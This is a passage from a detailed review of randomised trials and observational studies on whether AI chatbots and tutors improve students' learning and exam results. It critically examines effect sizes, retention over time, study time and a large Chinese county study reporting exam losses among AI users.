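Extra time is less likely to explain the results from Sierra Leone, where pupils used a chatbot in existing lessons. The LearnLM Team (2026) randomly assigned 48 maths classes, with 1,763 pupils in grades 7 and 8, either to continue as usual or to use Guided Learning, a tutoring mode in Google's Gemini chatbot, in half of their weekly lessons. After eight weeks, the Gemini classes scored 0.26 SD higher on a maths test taken without AI. This is better evidence that a chatbot can improve ordinary teaching, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from Gemini and how much from the teachers who organised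 the lessons around it.

### Changing only the order of the problems

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most tightly controlled of these trials. Two of the researchers, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, had also worked on the Turkish experiment. Students at ten high schools in Taipei took a five-month Python course with the same lessons, practice platform and chatbot. The chatbot withheld answers until a student had made a substantial effort. The researchers varied only how the platform chose the next practice problem.

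Each of the ten modules had a bank of 40 problems at four levels of difficulty, and homework usually required about 15 of them. The control group got a fixed sequence that went from easy to hard. For the other group, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem. It worked roughly as follows:

1. It started with a guess about the student, based on a survey, results from earlier modules, and data from a pilot study.
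2. It turned this guess into many possible profiles, each with a starting level, a learning speed and a ceiling on how well the student could eventually do. Each profile had a probability.
3. After each problem, it raised the probability of the profiles that best matched what the student had just done.
4. It simulated many possible sequences of easier and harder problems, picked the sequence with the best predicted result, and gave the student the first problem in it. Then it repeated the process.

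The LLM helped with the third step. Older adaptive programs often record only whether an answer was right or wrong. That works badly for programming, because beginners rarely write correct code on the first try and would seem never to learn anything. The LLM therefore estimated how many serious attempts a student had made, ignoring changes such as corrected typos. It also assessed whether the student had used the chatbot to understand the problem or just to ask for the answer.

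At the end of the course, students took a written exam in person, without digital devices. The group given adaptive problems scored 0.15 SD higher (p < 0.05). This result covers 770 of the 1,047 participants, after the researchers excluded those who had dropped out, been flagged for cheating, or taken a version of the programme that wasn't comparable. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups.

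Chung and colleagues equate the gain with six to nine months of schooling by dividing 0.15 SD by the 0.20 to 0.30 SD that students in strong school systems typically gain in a year. But that yearly figure is for general school skills. A beginner's knowledge of Python can grow very quickly in a first course, so the comparison makes a fairly small effect sound too large.

The gain went almost entirely to beginners, who scored 0.22 SD higher. The estimate for students who already knew some Python was 0.01 SD. A fixed sequence may move too fast for some beginners and too slowly for others, which would explain their gain but not why experienced students gained almost nothing from skipping easy material.

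Students in the two groups finished almost the same number of problems, but those with adaptive problems made more attempts and spent more time on the platform. These differences could statistically account for nearly the whole gain. Chung and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the extra work caused the gain, since they did not randomly assign how long students worked. If it did, the algorithm helped mainly by keeping students at work, perhaps because the problems were neither boring nor hopeless. They describe the gain as requiring no more instruction time, which is true of the lessons, but the students spent more time working.

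Everyone had the chatbot, so the trial provides no evidence on whether having one was better than having none. It does show that changes outside the chat can improve a tutor.

### Which parts of the design matter?

Most of the successful tutors encouraged students to make an attempt before getting much help. PS2 Pal gave help one step at a time, and LearnLM asked questions rather than explaining everything at once. The designers also avoided relying on the model alone for correct answers. Kestin supplied solutions, Eedi supplied explanations of each mistake, and in Taipei a program and then a teaching assistant checked every practice problem. Only the Taipei system adapted the difficulty to the student.

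It is also the only one of these features that the trials above tested separately. But Chung and colleagues compared their algorithm with a fixed sequence rather than a simpler adaptive program, so it remains unclear how much the LLM's analysis of students' work contributed to the exam result.

Checked solutions are probably necessary when a model makes many mistakes, as GPT-4 did on the Turkish problems, but they aren't enough on their own. GPT Tutor and the GPT-5 chatbot in the fractions experiments both had them, and neither raised scores.

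The evidence for guiding students in steps is mixed. Bassner and colleagues (2026) gave programming students at the Technical University of Munich a 90-minute Java exercise. Some used Iris, a tutor designed to guide them in stages, some used unrestricted ChatGPT, and a control group had no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise than the control group. Contractor and Reyes calculate that, on a supervised test without AI, the Iris group gained 0.07 SD less than the control group and the ChatGPT group 0.01 SD less. Both differences are too small to distinguish from zero. With 275 students left in the analysis, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, but it found no sign that Iris taught more than ChatGPT.

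Requiring students to try a problem before using a tutor also lacks clear support from a direct test. In a Berlin experiment by Fischer and colleagues (2025), students who had to read for ten minutes before opening a tutor did no better than those who could use it immediately. Trying a problem first may still help, since solving problems isn't the same as reading. For now, the evidence for it comes more from older research on learning than from trials of LLM tutors.

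### The average effect, and why the spread matters more

Contractor and Reyes combined their own experiment with 13 others that compared students who used AI with students who did not, then tested both groups without it. The average of the 26 estimates, four of them from their own experiment, was 0.18 SD. That is quite good for education, where the median effect was 0.10 SD in a review they cite of 747 randomised trials of educational programmes.

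To calculate the average, they used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from one trial to another. Each estimate gets a weight:

weight = 1 ÷ (standard error² + variance of the true effects between trials)

The average effect of 0.18 is the sum of each trial's effect times its weight, divided by the sum of the weights. When trials disagree a lot, the weights become more equal. Suppose one trial has a standard error of 0.05 and a smaller one has 0.20. If the true effect were the same everywhere, the first would count 16 times as much as the second. If true effects varied with a standard deviation of 0.2, it would count less than twice as much. Small trials can therefore have a lot of influence on the average.

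They also produced the most extreme results, as a selection of the estimates shows:

| Students and subject | Students in the trial | Effect on a test without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sierra Leone, maths | 1,763 | 0.26 SD |
| Turkey, maths | 839 | −0.19 (GPT Base), −0.01 (GPT Tutor) |
| Nigeria, English | 759 | 0.24 (English test), 0.21 (school exam) |
| Berlin, economics | 334 | 0.34 (immediate access), 0.13 (delayed access) |
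| Munich, Java programming | 275 | −0.07 (Iris), −0.01 (ChatGPT) |
| Wuhan, dental skills | 187 | 0.67 |
| Jinan University, orthopaedics | 110 | 0.40 |
| Construction engineering | 95 | 0.86 (guided use), 0.09 (unguided use) |
| Cyprus, radiation biology | 77 | 0.52 |
| Sun Yat-sen University, children's cardiology | 77 | −0.07 |

All six estimates of 0.40 or more came from trials with fewer than 200 students. Two of the six are from programming experiments not in the table. Effects in the five papers with more than 300 students were between −0.19 and 0.34. Publication bias could explain this pattern, but the small trials may also have been more intensive or better suited to the tool.

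The 26 estimates are not independent, because several pairs share a control group and all four from Contractor and Reyes come from the same undergraduates. The rules for including a trial also kept some of the best-known evidence on both sides out of the average. Trials had to have a comparison group without AI, or an active substitute for it, which ruled out the Harvard, UK and Taipei trials. The participants also had to be students, which excluded the programmers and the American adults whose scores had fallen.

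Even a precise average effect would be of limited use to a school, because results vary with the chatbot and how it is used. Something like GPT Base may lower scores, while teacher-led sessions might raise them by about 0.2 SD. Contractor and Reyes argue that the results depend largely on what the AI does during practice: scores tend to fall when it can do the work for students and rise when it acts as a coach. The results at the two extremes fit this explanation well. In the construction-engineering trial, students with a structured way of prompting the AI gained 0.86 SD, while those without one gained almost nothing. But Iris acted as a coach and didn't help, and the undergraduates in Contractor and Reyes's own experiment learned more with unrestricted ChatGPT. The explanation is plausible as a tendency but would predict individual results poorly.

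New trials may well change the average. By December 2026, Stanford SCALE's *Research Study Repository* listed 172 entries under randomised trials of AI in education, a category that also covers tools for teachers and for mental health. The latest included a large trial in rural China and a trial of a tutor built into university courses.

Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, reviewed the research up to August 2026 and answered their title's question with a "conditional yes". They chose not to calculate an average because they judged that the trials differed too much in their subjects, students, length and comparison groups, and in what their tests measured. They credit LLM tutors with improving learning in several controlled studies, including the Harvard and Taipei trials. They also describe Ruffle&Riley, a tutor that made students more engaged but gave them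 no significant short-term learning advantage over reading.

Adak and colleagues' review suggests that researchers have spent far more effort on making tutors behave like good teachers than on finding out what students learn from them. Of the 88 studies they classified, 76 assessed the quality of the teaching or something closer to learning, such as students' progress on a task, but only ten measured learning in real students. They warn against treating the other 78 as failures, since many had a different aim, such as building a simulated student. Their selection is also incomplete. It omits the Turkish experiment, and only the Berlin trial appears in both their ten and the 13 that Contractor and Reyes used. Only one of the 88 studies met the review's standard for evidence of transfer or delayed retention.

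## Do the gains last after the session?

The gains sometimes last, at least for a short time. Undergraduates at an American college who had studied a new topic with AI were still ahead a week later, and adults who had practised writing cover letters with it were still ahead the next day. But Brazilian students who prepared a topic with ChatGPT scored lower after 45 days than classmates who had worked without it. In a Tokyo experiment, the result depended on the task. Only a few experiments have retested people after a delay, and they differ in many ways besides the length of that delay.

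### One week later at Middlebury College

The essay-writing experiment by Contractor and Reyes is the most careful of these experiments. Its 211 students attended Middlebury College in Vermont and were academically strong, with an average SAT score of 1386. Contractor and Reyes publicly registered the trial four days before its start date in April 2025.

In the second session, students answered ten new multiple-choice questions and wrote a 20-minute essay, all without help. They earned $50 for attending both sessions but $5 for the first alone, and 204 of the 211 came back. The researchers had not told them to expect more tests. Only about 5 percent had looked up anything on their topic between sessions, so extra study can't explain much of the result.

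| Test | Average score without AI | Gain from access to AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just after studying | 56.3% | 6.7 points (0.27 SD) |
| One week later | 49.5% | 5.1 points (0.27 SD) |

These estimates come from the July 2026 version of the paper and replace the slightly different ones used earlier to explain effect sizes. After a week, about three-quarters of the gain remained when measured in points, and all of it remained when measured in standard deviations. The 95 percent confidence interval for the later gain is wide, from about 0.6 to 9.6 points, so the true advantage may have shrunk, held steady or grown.

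Some of the gain on the first test may have come from cheating. In the control group, 4.9 percent of students were caught breaking the rules by proctors or admitted it later. The rate was 12.6 percentage points higher in the AI group, who had ChatGPT open in a browser tab. Rule-breakers scored 17.4 points higher than other students. If cheating caused that whole difference, the extra cheating added 0.126 × 17.4, or about 2.2 points, to the AI group's average. The real gain on the first test would then be 4.5 points. The gain a week later, when nobody had access to AI, was slightly larger, so the advantage may not have faded.

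The essays provide weaker evidence. The AI group's overall marks were 0.17 SD higher on the first essay, half the figure given earlier, and 0.20 SD higher on the second, but either difference could be due to chance. On the second essay, the AI group scored significantly higher for clear writing (0.30 SD) and relevance to the question (0.26 SD). Its marks for accuracy, evidence and organisation were also higher, but not significantly. Two significant results out of five are encouraging but could partly be luck.

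### Students who had AI explain and students who had it write

Contractor and Reyes had an LLM classify the students' chat logs by what the students had asked ChatGPT to do. Of the students who used it, 49 percent had it work with them, for example by explaining a concept or commenting on a draft. Another 32 percent had it do the work for them, 8 percent did both, and the rest only chatted about other things. The table compares the first two groups with the control group, in standard deviations. Each row includes the students who did both.

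| How students used ChatGPT | Test, same day | Test, a week later | Essay written with AI | Essay a week later, without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To explain or give feedback | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| To do the work | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.02 |

Students who had ChatGPT do the work handed in much better essays, but their advantage disappeared when they had to write alone, as one would expect if the quality had come from ChatGPT. An AI-writing detector flagged 54 percent of their text in the first session, compared with 21 percent for the students who had asked for explanations.

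The test scores are less clear. Both groups' advantage fell by about 0.15 SD over the week. Contractor and Reyes emphasise that the gains lasted for students who had asked for explanations, but those students started the week further ahead. None of the four figures for the second session is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and the gaps between the two rows are small compared with their margins of error.

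As with the programmers learning Trio, the difference may also come from which students chose each way of using the tool. Students who had ChatGPT do the work spent 8 percent less time on the assignment, and 17 percent less on reading and searching, than those who asked for explanations. They may have been less interested in the topic to begin with.

### What the Middlebury students believed

Judging by the tests, the AI group learned more than the control group, but these students did not feel more knowledgeable than the control group did. The control group rated their knowledge of the topic at 1.6 out of 10 before the session and 4.8 after it, and the AI group's ratings rose by almost the same amount. A week later, the control group's average had fallen to 3.8. The AI group's was 0.18 higher, which was not a significant difference.

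They did enjoy it more, rating their enjoyment 0.66 points higher on a ten-point scale. Enjoyment and perceived learning can evidently come apart.

After the second test, students estimated how many questions they had answered correctly and how many they would have got right in the other group. Those who had been allowed to use AI thought it had raised their score by 3.8 points on average, close to the measured gain of 5.1. Control students, who had studied without AI, thought it would have raised theirs by 25.2 points, about five times the measured gain. An accurate average can still include large individual errors, and more students in the AI group than in the control group thought AI made no difference.

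Both groups also underestimated their scores, guessing about 37 percent when the actual average was 51 percent. The AI group guessed the same as the control group but scored higher, so they were, if anything, more underconfident. This is a counterexample to the idea that chatbots make students overconfident. But students made these estimates a week after using AI and just after a hard test, and they might have been more optimistic while still using ChatGPT.

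### Forty-five days later in Brazil

The experiment with the longest delay also had the most worrying result. *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 120 business undergraduates at a large Brazilian university. The students had two weeks to research a topic in AI and give a ten-minute presentation to a small group of classmates. Half could use ChatGPT however they liked, while the others could use course notes, textbooks, library databases and ordinary web searches, but no chatbots.

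About 45 days later, Barcaui invited the students to a session without telling them its purpose and gave them a supervised test of 20 multiple-choice questions. Many of the questions required applying an idea to a new situation. The ChatGPT group averaged 57.5 percent and the comparison group 68.5 percent, a difference of 0.68 SD (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 1.12, p = 0.002). A difference of that size would put the average student in the ChatGPT group at about the 25th percentile of the comparison group.

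Only 85 of the 120 students took the test. The two groups lost similar numbers, leaving 43 and 42, which makes a serious bias less likely but doesn't rule one out. For example, the weakest students in one group and the busiest in the other might have skipped the test.

Barcaui concludes that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, but the trial can't show this because it had no test just after the presentations. The forgetting curves in the paper start both groups at 100 percent. The ChatGPT group may have forgotten faster, or they may have learned less in the first place and forgotten at the same rate. A student would do equally badly on the day of the test either way, but regular review would help with forgetting, while better initial study would help with poor learning.

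It is also unclear how much of the tested material each student had studied. Barcaui writes that each student received one topic and that the test covered all the topics evenly, but also that everyone studied the same set of topics. If students mainly researched their own topic, much of the test measured what they had learned from other people's presentations. Barcaui did not check whether the comparison group avoided chatbots. If some of them used one, the study may have underestimated the loss.

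The biggest difficulty is that the ChatGPT users studied less, by their own account averaging 3.2 hours against 5.8 for the others. When Barcaui adjusted for this, the gap in scores shrank from 11 points to 6.5 but remained statistically significant. However, few students in the two groups studied for similar lengths of time. Judging from the reported averages and spreads, only about one in ten ChatGPT users reached 4.5 hours, and only about one in seven of the others stopped before then. The adjustment therefore depends heavily on assumptions about how much ChatGPT users would have learned if they had studied much longer. The published statistics for study time are also inconsistent. Barcaui gives a t value of 4.92, but the averages and spreads imply one of about 11. The groups' study times clearly differed either way, but the mismatch is another reason not to rely on the adjusted figure.

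Barcaui's trial is decent evidence that giving students ChatGPT and letting them decide how long to study can reduce how much they know weeks later. It is much weaker evidence that students learn less from an hour of study with ChatGPT than from an hour without it. Barcaui suggests that ChatGPT may have given students "borrowed competence", a feeling of mastery based on its fluent explanations, but the trial did not measure how much they thought they knew.

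### Two tasks in Tokyo

*Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning* reports two randomised experiments at Komazawa University in Tokyo whose results appear opposite. In both, some students could use Google's chatbot (Bard, later Gemini) during a learning activity, and all students did a similar task without it 14 days later.

The first experiment, in December 2023, tested essay writing with 50 students and showed no clear harm from using the chatbot. Students who had used it averaged 6.50 on the later essay, and the others averaged 6.23. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.1 points worse with the chatbot to 1.6 points better, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible.

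The second experiment, in July 2024, had 65 students and was about creating references. This time, the students who had used the chatbot scored lower two weeks later, averaging 5.98 compared with 7.54 for the others. The difference of 1.30 SD is the largest loss in any of these experiments.

The researchers suggest that formatting rules explain the different results. References must follow a strict and tedious format, so students may have let the chatbot handle it and never learned the rules, whereas essays have no such rules. This explanation seems plausible and fits the losses in maths and programming, where the chatbot could also do exactly what the later test required. But the experiments used different students and took place seven months apart, so other differences between them could have contributed.

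### Cover letters and the value of an example

The clearest case of people learning more while doing less also comes from writing. For their main experiment in *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,238 adults online. Everyone read a short lesson on five principles of clear professional writing, such as using fewer words. Some then practised by rewriting a bad cover letter with an AI tool that applied the principles instantly, others rewrote it alone, and a third group did not practise. Everyone then rewrote a different letter without AI.

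People who had practised with the tool wrote better letters than those who had practised alone, by 0.38 SD, though they had typed far less and reported less effort. The next day, 87 percent of the participants took another test, and the advantage was 0.41 SD. Nearly two-thirds of a separate sample of 150 people, who were shown the design in advance, had predicted that practising alone would teach more.

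A later experiment with 2,003 people helps explain the result. One group saw a letter that the AI had improved but did no editing themselves. They did as well on the test as those who had used the tool, both at first and a day later. The benefit evidently came from seeing a good example, which a textbook could also have supplied. Lira and colleagues argue that AI can produce examples on demand that fit what the learner is working on. They also point out that learners can see from a polished letter how to apply the principles, but can often learn little from the answer to a maths problem about how to find it.

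The size of the benefit depends on who judges the letters. The main scores came from GPT-4o, which rated each letter on the five principles the lesson had taught and the AI tool had applied. Claude, another company's model, gave similar results. When people compared pairs of letters and picked the applicant they would rather interview, the AI group had a small but real advantage. They chose its letters 54 percent of the time and letters by those who had practised alone 50 percent of the time.

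The comparison was also easy to beat. People who had spent a few minutes rewriting without help did no better the next day than people who had not practised at all. In a third experiment, Lira and colleagues used a stronger comparison, feedback from professional editors. The AI group's letters scored 0.20 SD higher on the five principles, but human judges liked the two groups' letters equally. That experiment had no delayed test.

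As at Middlebury, people who used the tool showed no sign of overconfidence. In the main experiment, they improved more than the other groups but rated their learning and writing skill about the same as those groups did.

Contractor and Reyes cite one other positive result, from a 2023 experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues with beginners learning to program. A week later, those who had practised with an AI code generator scored 0.41 SD higher on a test of modifying code, even though the effect on the immediate test had been close to zero.

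### What students do with AI after the first lesson

All these experiments included little or no practice between the session and the final test, whereas students in a real course keep practising. In *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) compared ways of using AI for this continued practice over seven weeks.

Pretesting means trying to answer questions on a topic before being taught it. Most of the answers are wrong, but the attempt can prepare students to notice what matters in the lesson. In the AI version, which Akgun and Toker had studied in *Struggle First, Prompt Later* (2025), a chatbot adapts its questions to the student's answers. For the new study, 89 American undergraduates did an AI pretest on multiple regression, a statistical method, then studied the course materials and took a first test. Akgun and Toker randomly assigned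 them to three kinds of follow-up, each with three practice sessions:

- The chatbot asked questions that the student had to answer from memory, and chose them according to earlier answers.
- It asked a fixed series of questions, without feedback.
- The student asked the chatbot whatever they liked.

On a test at the end of the semester, the groups averaged 78.2, 74.6 and 67.3 out of 100 in that order, adjusted for their scores on the first test. Only the difference between the first and last groups was clearly significant (p = 0.003). Adapting the questions made little detectable difference, but having to answer questions at all may have mattered more. This agrees with many studies of retrieval practice, which find that people remember more when they practise recalling something than when they reread it. Raters who read the chat logs also judged that students directing their own sessions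 put in much less effort.

The study doesn't really answer the question in its title. Every student did the AI pretest and used AI afterwards, so the results can't show whether the pretest had any lasting benefit or whether AI helped more than ordinary study. Students also practised during the seven weeks, so the final test measured continued practice more than memory after a seven-week gap. Akgun and Toker do not state whether they barred AI from that test.

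The researchers also excluded students who had not followed the procedures, leaving groups of 27, 28 and 34. If this removed more of the less diligent students from the two demanding conditions than from the third, the averages for those two conditions would be too high. Scores on the first test also did not predict scores on the last one, although the two were equivalent versions of the same 14 questions. This suggests that the test may not have measured the skill very precisely.

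### Why the results differ

Arranged by delay, the experiments that compared AI with no AI seem to show a gain turning into a loss.

| What people practised | Delay | Later score of the AI group, compared with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cover letters | 1 day | 0.41 SD higher |
| A new topic, at Middlebury | 1 week | 0.27 SD higher |
| Beginners' programming | 1 week | 0.41 SD higher |
| Essay writing, in Tokyo | 2 weeks | No clear difference |
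| Creating references, in Tokyo | 2 weeks | 1.30 SD lower |
| A topic in AI, in Brazil | 45 days | 0.68 SD lower |

But each row comes from different people doing different work, and the delay probably doesn't explain the differences between rows. When researchers tested the same people twice, the advantage did not clearly shrink. The two Tokyo experiments had very different results despite having the same delay.

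Study time better explains the contrast between Middlebury and Brazil. At Middlebury, both groups used about 33 of their 35 minutes, but AI led students to spend a smaller share of that time writing and a larger share reading and searching. In Brazil, students could stop when they felt ready, and those with ChatGPT stopped much sooner.

Both results could therefore be true of the same tool. Suppose a Brazilian student who knew nothing would have scored 20 percent by guessing among five options. The ChatGPT group then gained 37.5 points in 3.2 hours, or about 12 points an hour, and the others gained 48.5 points in 5.8 hours, or about 8 an hour. This is a rough illustration, since students usually learn more in the first hour of study than in the sixth, and these students surely knew something already. But a tool can make each hour more productive and still leave students knowing less, if they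 respond by studying less. Contractor and Reyes make the same point about their own results, which they describe as learning per unit of time. They do not claim that wider use of AI would raise learning overall.

The results also depend on what the comparison group did. People practising cover letters alone got no example of a good one, so the AI group had an advantage. The Brazilian comparison group had textbooks and search engines and put in nearly six hours of work, so it was much harder to outperform.

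The kind of test seems to explain the difference between the Tokyo experiments, but not the one between Middlebury and Brazil. The Middlebury and Brazil experiments both used multiple-choice questions about an unfamiliar subject, after students had produced an essay or a presentation. A trial could separate the effects of study time and test delay by letting some students choose their study time, fixing it for others, and testing everyone the same day and again after several weeks, but none of these experiments did that.

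*Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (2025) compared ChatGPT, Google and no tool on tasks of increasing complexity. ChatGPT and Google helped at first, but that did not necessarily lead to better retention. On the most complex tasks, which involved combining ideas, judging them and creating something new, the group without tools scored highest on the later test. This is another reason not to rely on a single type of question.

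### How long is long enough?

Forty-five days is less than half of a 15-week semester. The other delays were shorter, including three days in an experiment by Kreijkes and colleagues that compared LLM use with note-taking. A student who takes calculus in the first year may need it in the third, and an employer may expect a graduate to remember it for decades.

Longer follow-ups are hard to run well because people drop out or researchers can retest only a few. *AI Cosmos* (2026), for example, describes a trial of 131 students preparing for the bar examination with three kinds of LLM tutor. The researchers planned to retest just 18 students in each group about four weeks later. Without statistical adjustments, a comparison of two groups that small has a good chance of detecting only a difference of about 0.9 SD or more, larger than almost any effect these tutors have produced.

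Both the delay and the amount of use were limited. The Middlebury students had one session with ChatGPT, and the people writing cover letters had a few minutes with their tool. Such experiments would not show gains or losses that build up over months of schoolwork. Strömberg and colleagues looked for these in China, where they could compare students' homework habits with their results on entrance exams taken two years later.

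## What happens to exam results over months and years of use?

In the largest study of ordinary school use, students' homework scores rose after they started using AI, but their closed-book exam scores fell by an estimated fifth within about six months. The study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), used records from 26,811 students in one Chinese county. A loss that large needs careful checking, and some details of the data are odd. Two American trials tested tutors that schools or a university gave their students. One found a small gain and the other found a loss that was uncertain, and in both many students hardly used the tutor.

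### Records from a Chinese county

The county is in central China and has more than a million people. In late June 2025, its education bureau asked students in grades 7 to 12 at nine schools whether they used generative AI, for how many hours a week, and in which month they had started. The bureau also supplied their exam results and weekly homework scores. Students opened and submitted homework on a digital platform, so the researchers knew roughly how long each assignment had taken.

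These students decided for themselves whether to use AI and which tool to use. Almost none used it in September 2022, when the records begin, but about 80 percent did by June 2025. Their favourites included Doubao and DeepSeek, two Chinese general-purpose chatbots.

The study covers 30 months of exams, but only the 8,466 students in grades 9 and 12 have records for the whole period. The bureau had results only from each student's current school, so students in grades 7 and 10 have one year of data. The average student has about 20 months of records.

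### Comparing changes instead of scores

These students chose whether to use AI, so a simple comparison of users with non-users could mislead for the reasons given earlier. Strömberg and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group's scores changed. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Month before the users started | Six months later | Change |
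| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 101 | 84 | −17 |
| Non-users | 99 | 102 | +3 |

The estimated effect is −17 − 3, or −20 points. Comparing only the groups' final scores would give a loss of 18 points, because it ignores the users' better start. Measuring only the users' change would give a loss of 17 points, because it ignores the improvement they would probably have made without AI.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI, the users' scores would have changed by the same amount as the non-users' scores. Researchers can't test this directly because they never see how the users would have scored without AI. But they can check whether the two groups' scores changed by similar amounts before any of the users started using AI.

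Students in the county started at different times, so the researchers made a separate comparison for each starting month:

effect = (users' score in a later month − their score in the month before starting) − (non-users' change over the same months)

The non-users here are students who hadn't started using AI by June 2025. The researchers then averaged the results across starting months. They scaled all scores so that the average for students not yet using AI was 100, which is why they report effects as percentages.

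### Better homework and worse exams

| Outcome | Time since starting to use AI | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Homework score | 6 to 10 months | 18% higher |
| Time per homework assignment | 6 to 10 months | 19 minutes shorter, from 64 |
| Monthly closed-book exams | 6 to 10 months | 20% lower |
| High-school entrance exam | 2 years or more | 24% lower |
| College entrance exam | 2 years or more | 18% lower |

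The loss on monthly exams grew for about six months and then levelled off. The Turkish students in the earlier experiment scored lower within a single 90-minute session, but their chatbot came loaded with the practice problems. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that the Chinese students first had to learn how to get their homework done with general-purpose tools. Gaps in knowledge may also have built up, since a student who hasn't learned last month's material will find this month's harder.

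Teachers wrote and graded the monthly exams, so they could have changed them as their classes got weaker. The researchers also looked at county-wide exams, in which students at different schools answer the same questions. These showed a similar loss of 23 percent.

The entrance exams matter much more to students because one determines which high school they can attend and the other alone determines college admission. Outside experts write and grade both, and the questions combine material from several years. The average user scored about 7 percent lower on each. The 24 and 18 percent figures apply only to students who had started using AI at least two years earlier.

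The researchers think the loss takes longer to appear on these exams because they cover older material. A student who started using AI in January 2025 had already learned most of what was on the exam that June. This is plausible, but everyone took these exams in the same month, so the students with the longest use were also the first to start. Few students used AI in early 2023, and those who did may have been unusual. The tools and the losses were also different then. The study can't fully separate the effect of two years' use from that of starting early.

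The researchers also could not check for parallel trends on an exam that students take only once. But among the college applicants, those who later became users and those who did not had almost identical scores on the high-school entrance exam in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. This makes it less likely that the users were weaker students all along.

### Which students lost most

The loss on monthly exams was largest in social sciences such as politics and geography, at 27 percent on average. It was about 22 percent in science and maths, 17 percent in English and 9 percent in Chinese. Most randomised trials have tested maths, programming or foreign languages, so they may have missed the subjects in which students lose most.

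Younger students lost more than older ones (24 percent compared with 17), perhaps because high schools supervised their students more closely. Boys lost slightly more than girls, mostly because they used AI for more hours. Students whose scores were in the top third before AI lost 24 points, and those in the bottom third lost 16. Part of that difference may be because students with high scores have more points to lose.

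Students who reported using AI for an hour a week or less lost 5 percent, while those who reported five hours or more lost 30 percent. This pattern could appear because AI caused the loss, or because students who had lost interest in school handed more of their work to a chatbot.

The loss in exam results after five months of use shrank from about 25 percent in early 2023 to about 16 percent in June 2025. It also shrank among students who had all started in October 2022, so a change in the kind of student using AI doesn't explain the trend. Students or teachers may have been adapting.

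### Homework that took too little time

Strömberg and colleagues did not see what students typed into their chatbots, so they inferred how students used them from homework times. Non-users generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81 percent finished faster than that. Their homework scores were about as high as chatbots get on similar questions, and their exam scores were very low. The researchers conclude that these students were outsourcing their homework. Half of the longer-term users finished in under 45 minutes, which the researchers call full outsourcing.

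Users who spent 50 to 65 minutes on homework did about as well on exams as non-users who spent the same time. These users had higher homework scores, so they probably used AI for their homework. Their exam scores before they started using AI were about average, which suggests they weren't simply the best students. They might still have had stricter parents or known better how to study with a chatbot. The researchers warn against assuming that spending longer on homework caused the better exam results. Requiring everyone to spend 50 minutes might not help students who spend the time copying.

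The lost homework time seems too small to explain the whole drop in exam scores. Users saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5 to 6 percent of the 42 to 44 hours they spent learning, but their scores fell by 20 percent. The researchers offer several reasons why an hour of homework might matter more than an average hour of learning. Answering questions from memory is an especially effective way to learn, and it may prepare students to follow the next lesson. Students who outsource weekend homework may also outsource smaller tasks during the week. These are reasonable guesses, but the study has no direct evidence for them.

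### Why nobody seemed to notice

If AI had this effect, someone in the county should have noticed it. Strömberg and colleagues give a different explanation for why each group that might have noticed it did not.

AI had only a small effect on the county's average exam score at first, because few students used it. The researchers calculate that it lowered the average by 3.4 percent over the two school years to June 2024. By June 2025, when most students used AI, the reduction was 9.9 percent.

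Teachers usually see a student's results in only one subject, where scores vary a lot. Even among non-users, about 4 percent of the monthly records show a fall as large as the one the researchers attribute to AI, so a teacher might think that a student was just having a bad term. That explanation is less convincing for a whole class. In a class of 55, a teacher would normally expect about two students to have fallen that far, but by 2025 there should have been many more.

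Students and their parents saw exam results in every subject, but the scores fell too slowly for them to notice the connection with AI, and homework scores were rising. Among users with above-average homework scores, those with the highest homework scores did worst on exams, so a parent checking homework would have got the wrong impression. Students may also have mistaken the ease of studying with AI for a sign that they were learning. The researchers did not ask students how much they thought they had learned, so this explanation relies on other studies.

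### Can the estimate be right?

The fall in monthly exam scores equals 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 8th percentile. Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the World Bank's Human Capital Project, calls the study careful and rigorous in the bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, but he also calls the effect extraordinarily large for education research.

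Some of the effect's size comes from how the researchers measured scores. They averaged each student's results across seven to nine subjects. Good and bad results partly cancel out, so these averages vary less between students than scores in any one subject. Dividing by this smaller spread makes the effect look bigger. In maths alone, the loss was 0.84 SD. But the spread they used includes students whose scores had already fallen after they started using AI. Students' average scores in September 2022 had an SD of only about 11 points, which would make the loss about 1.8 SD.

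Strömberg and colleagues also argue that their result is similar to the 17 percent loss in Turkey. But that percentage was large mainly because exam scores there were low. The Turkish loss was 0.19 standard deviations, less than a quarter of the loss in maths in China.

The starting dates are another possible problem, because students had to recall them, in some cases nearly three years later. Teachers told students to look up when they had registered for each tool, but the researchers don't know how many did. If students had often given dates that were too late, scores should have begun to fall before the reported dates, and they did not. Dates that were too early would make the loss seem to build up more slowly than it did. Neither mistake would create the appearance of a large loss if there were none. Still, the dates teenagers remembered match the changes in their scores surprisingly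 closely.

Some students may have denied using AI, especially because their teachers had sent them the survey. If many had done so, the reported non-users would have turned in a lot of fast, high-scoring homework, but the researchers saw little of it.

Users' and non-users' scores moved together in the months before AI use. The gap appeared because users' scores then fell, while non-users' scores stayed close to 100. By June 2025, only about a fifth of students were still non-users, and avoiding AI when most classmates use it may be a sign of strict parents or unusual determination. Either could raise non-users' exam scores over time, but neither would explain why users' scores fell.

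The researchers also tried comparing users with students who had not started yet, including those who started later. This should have changed the estimates at least slightly, but the paper's table gives the same estimates and standard errors for both comparison groups, to two decimal places, for exams, homework scores and homework time. That is very unlikely to happen by chance, so the check may not have run as intended.

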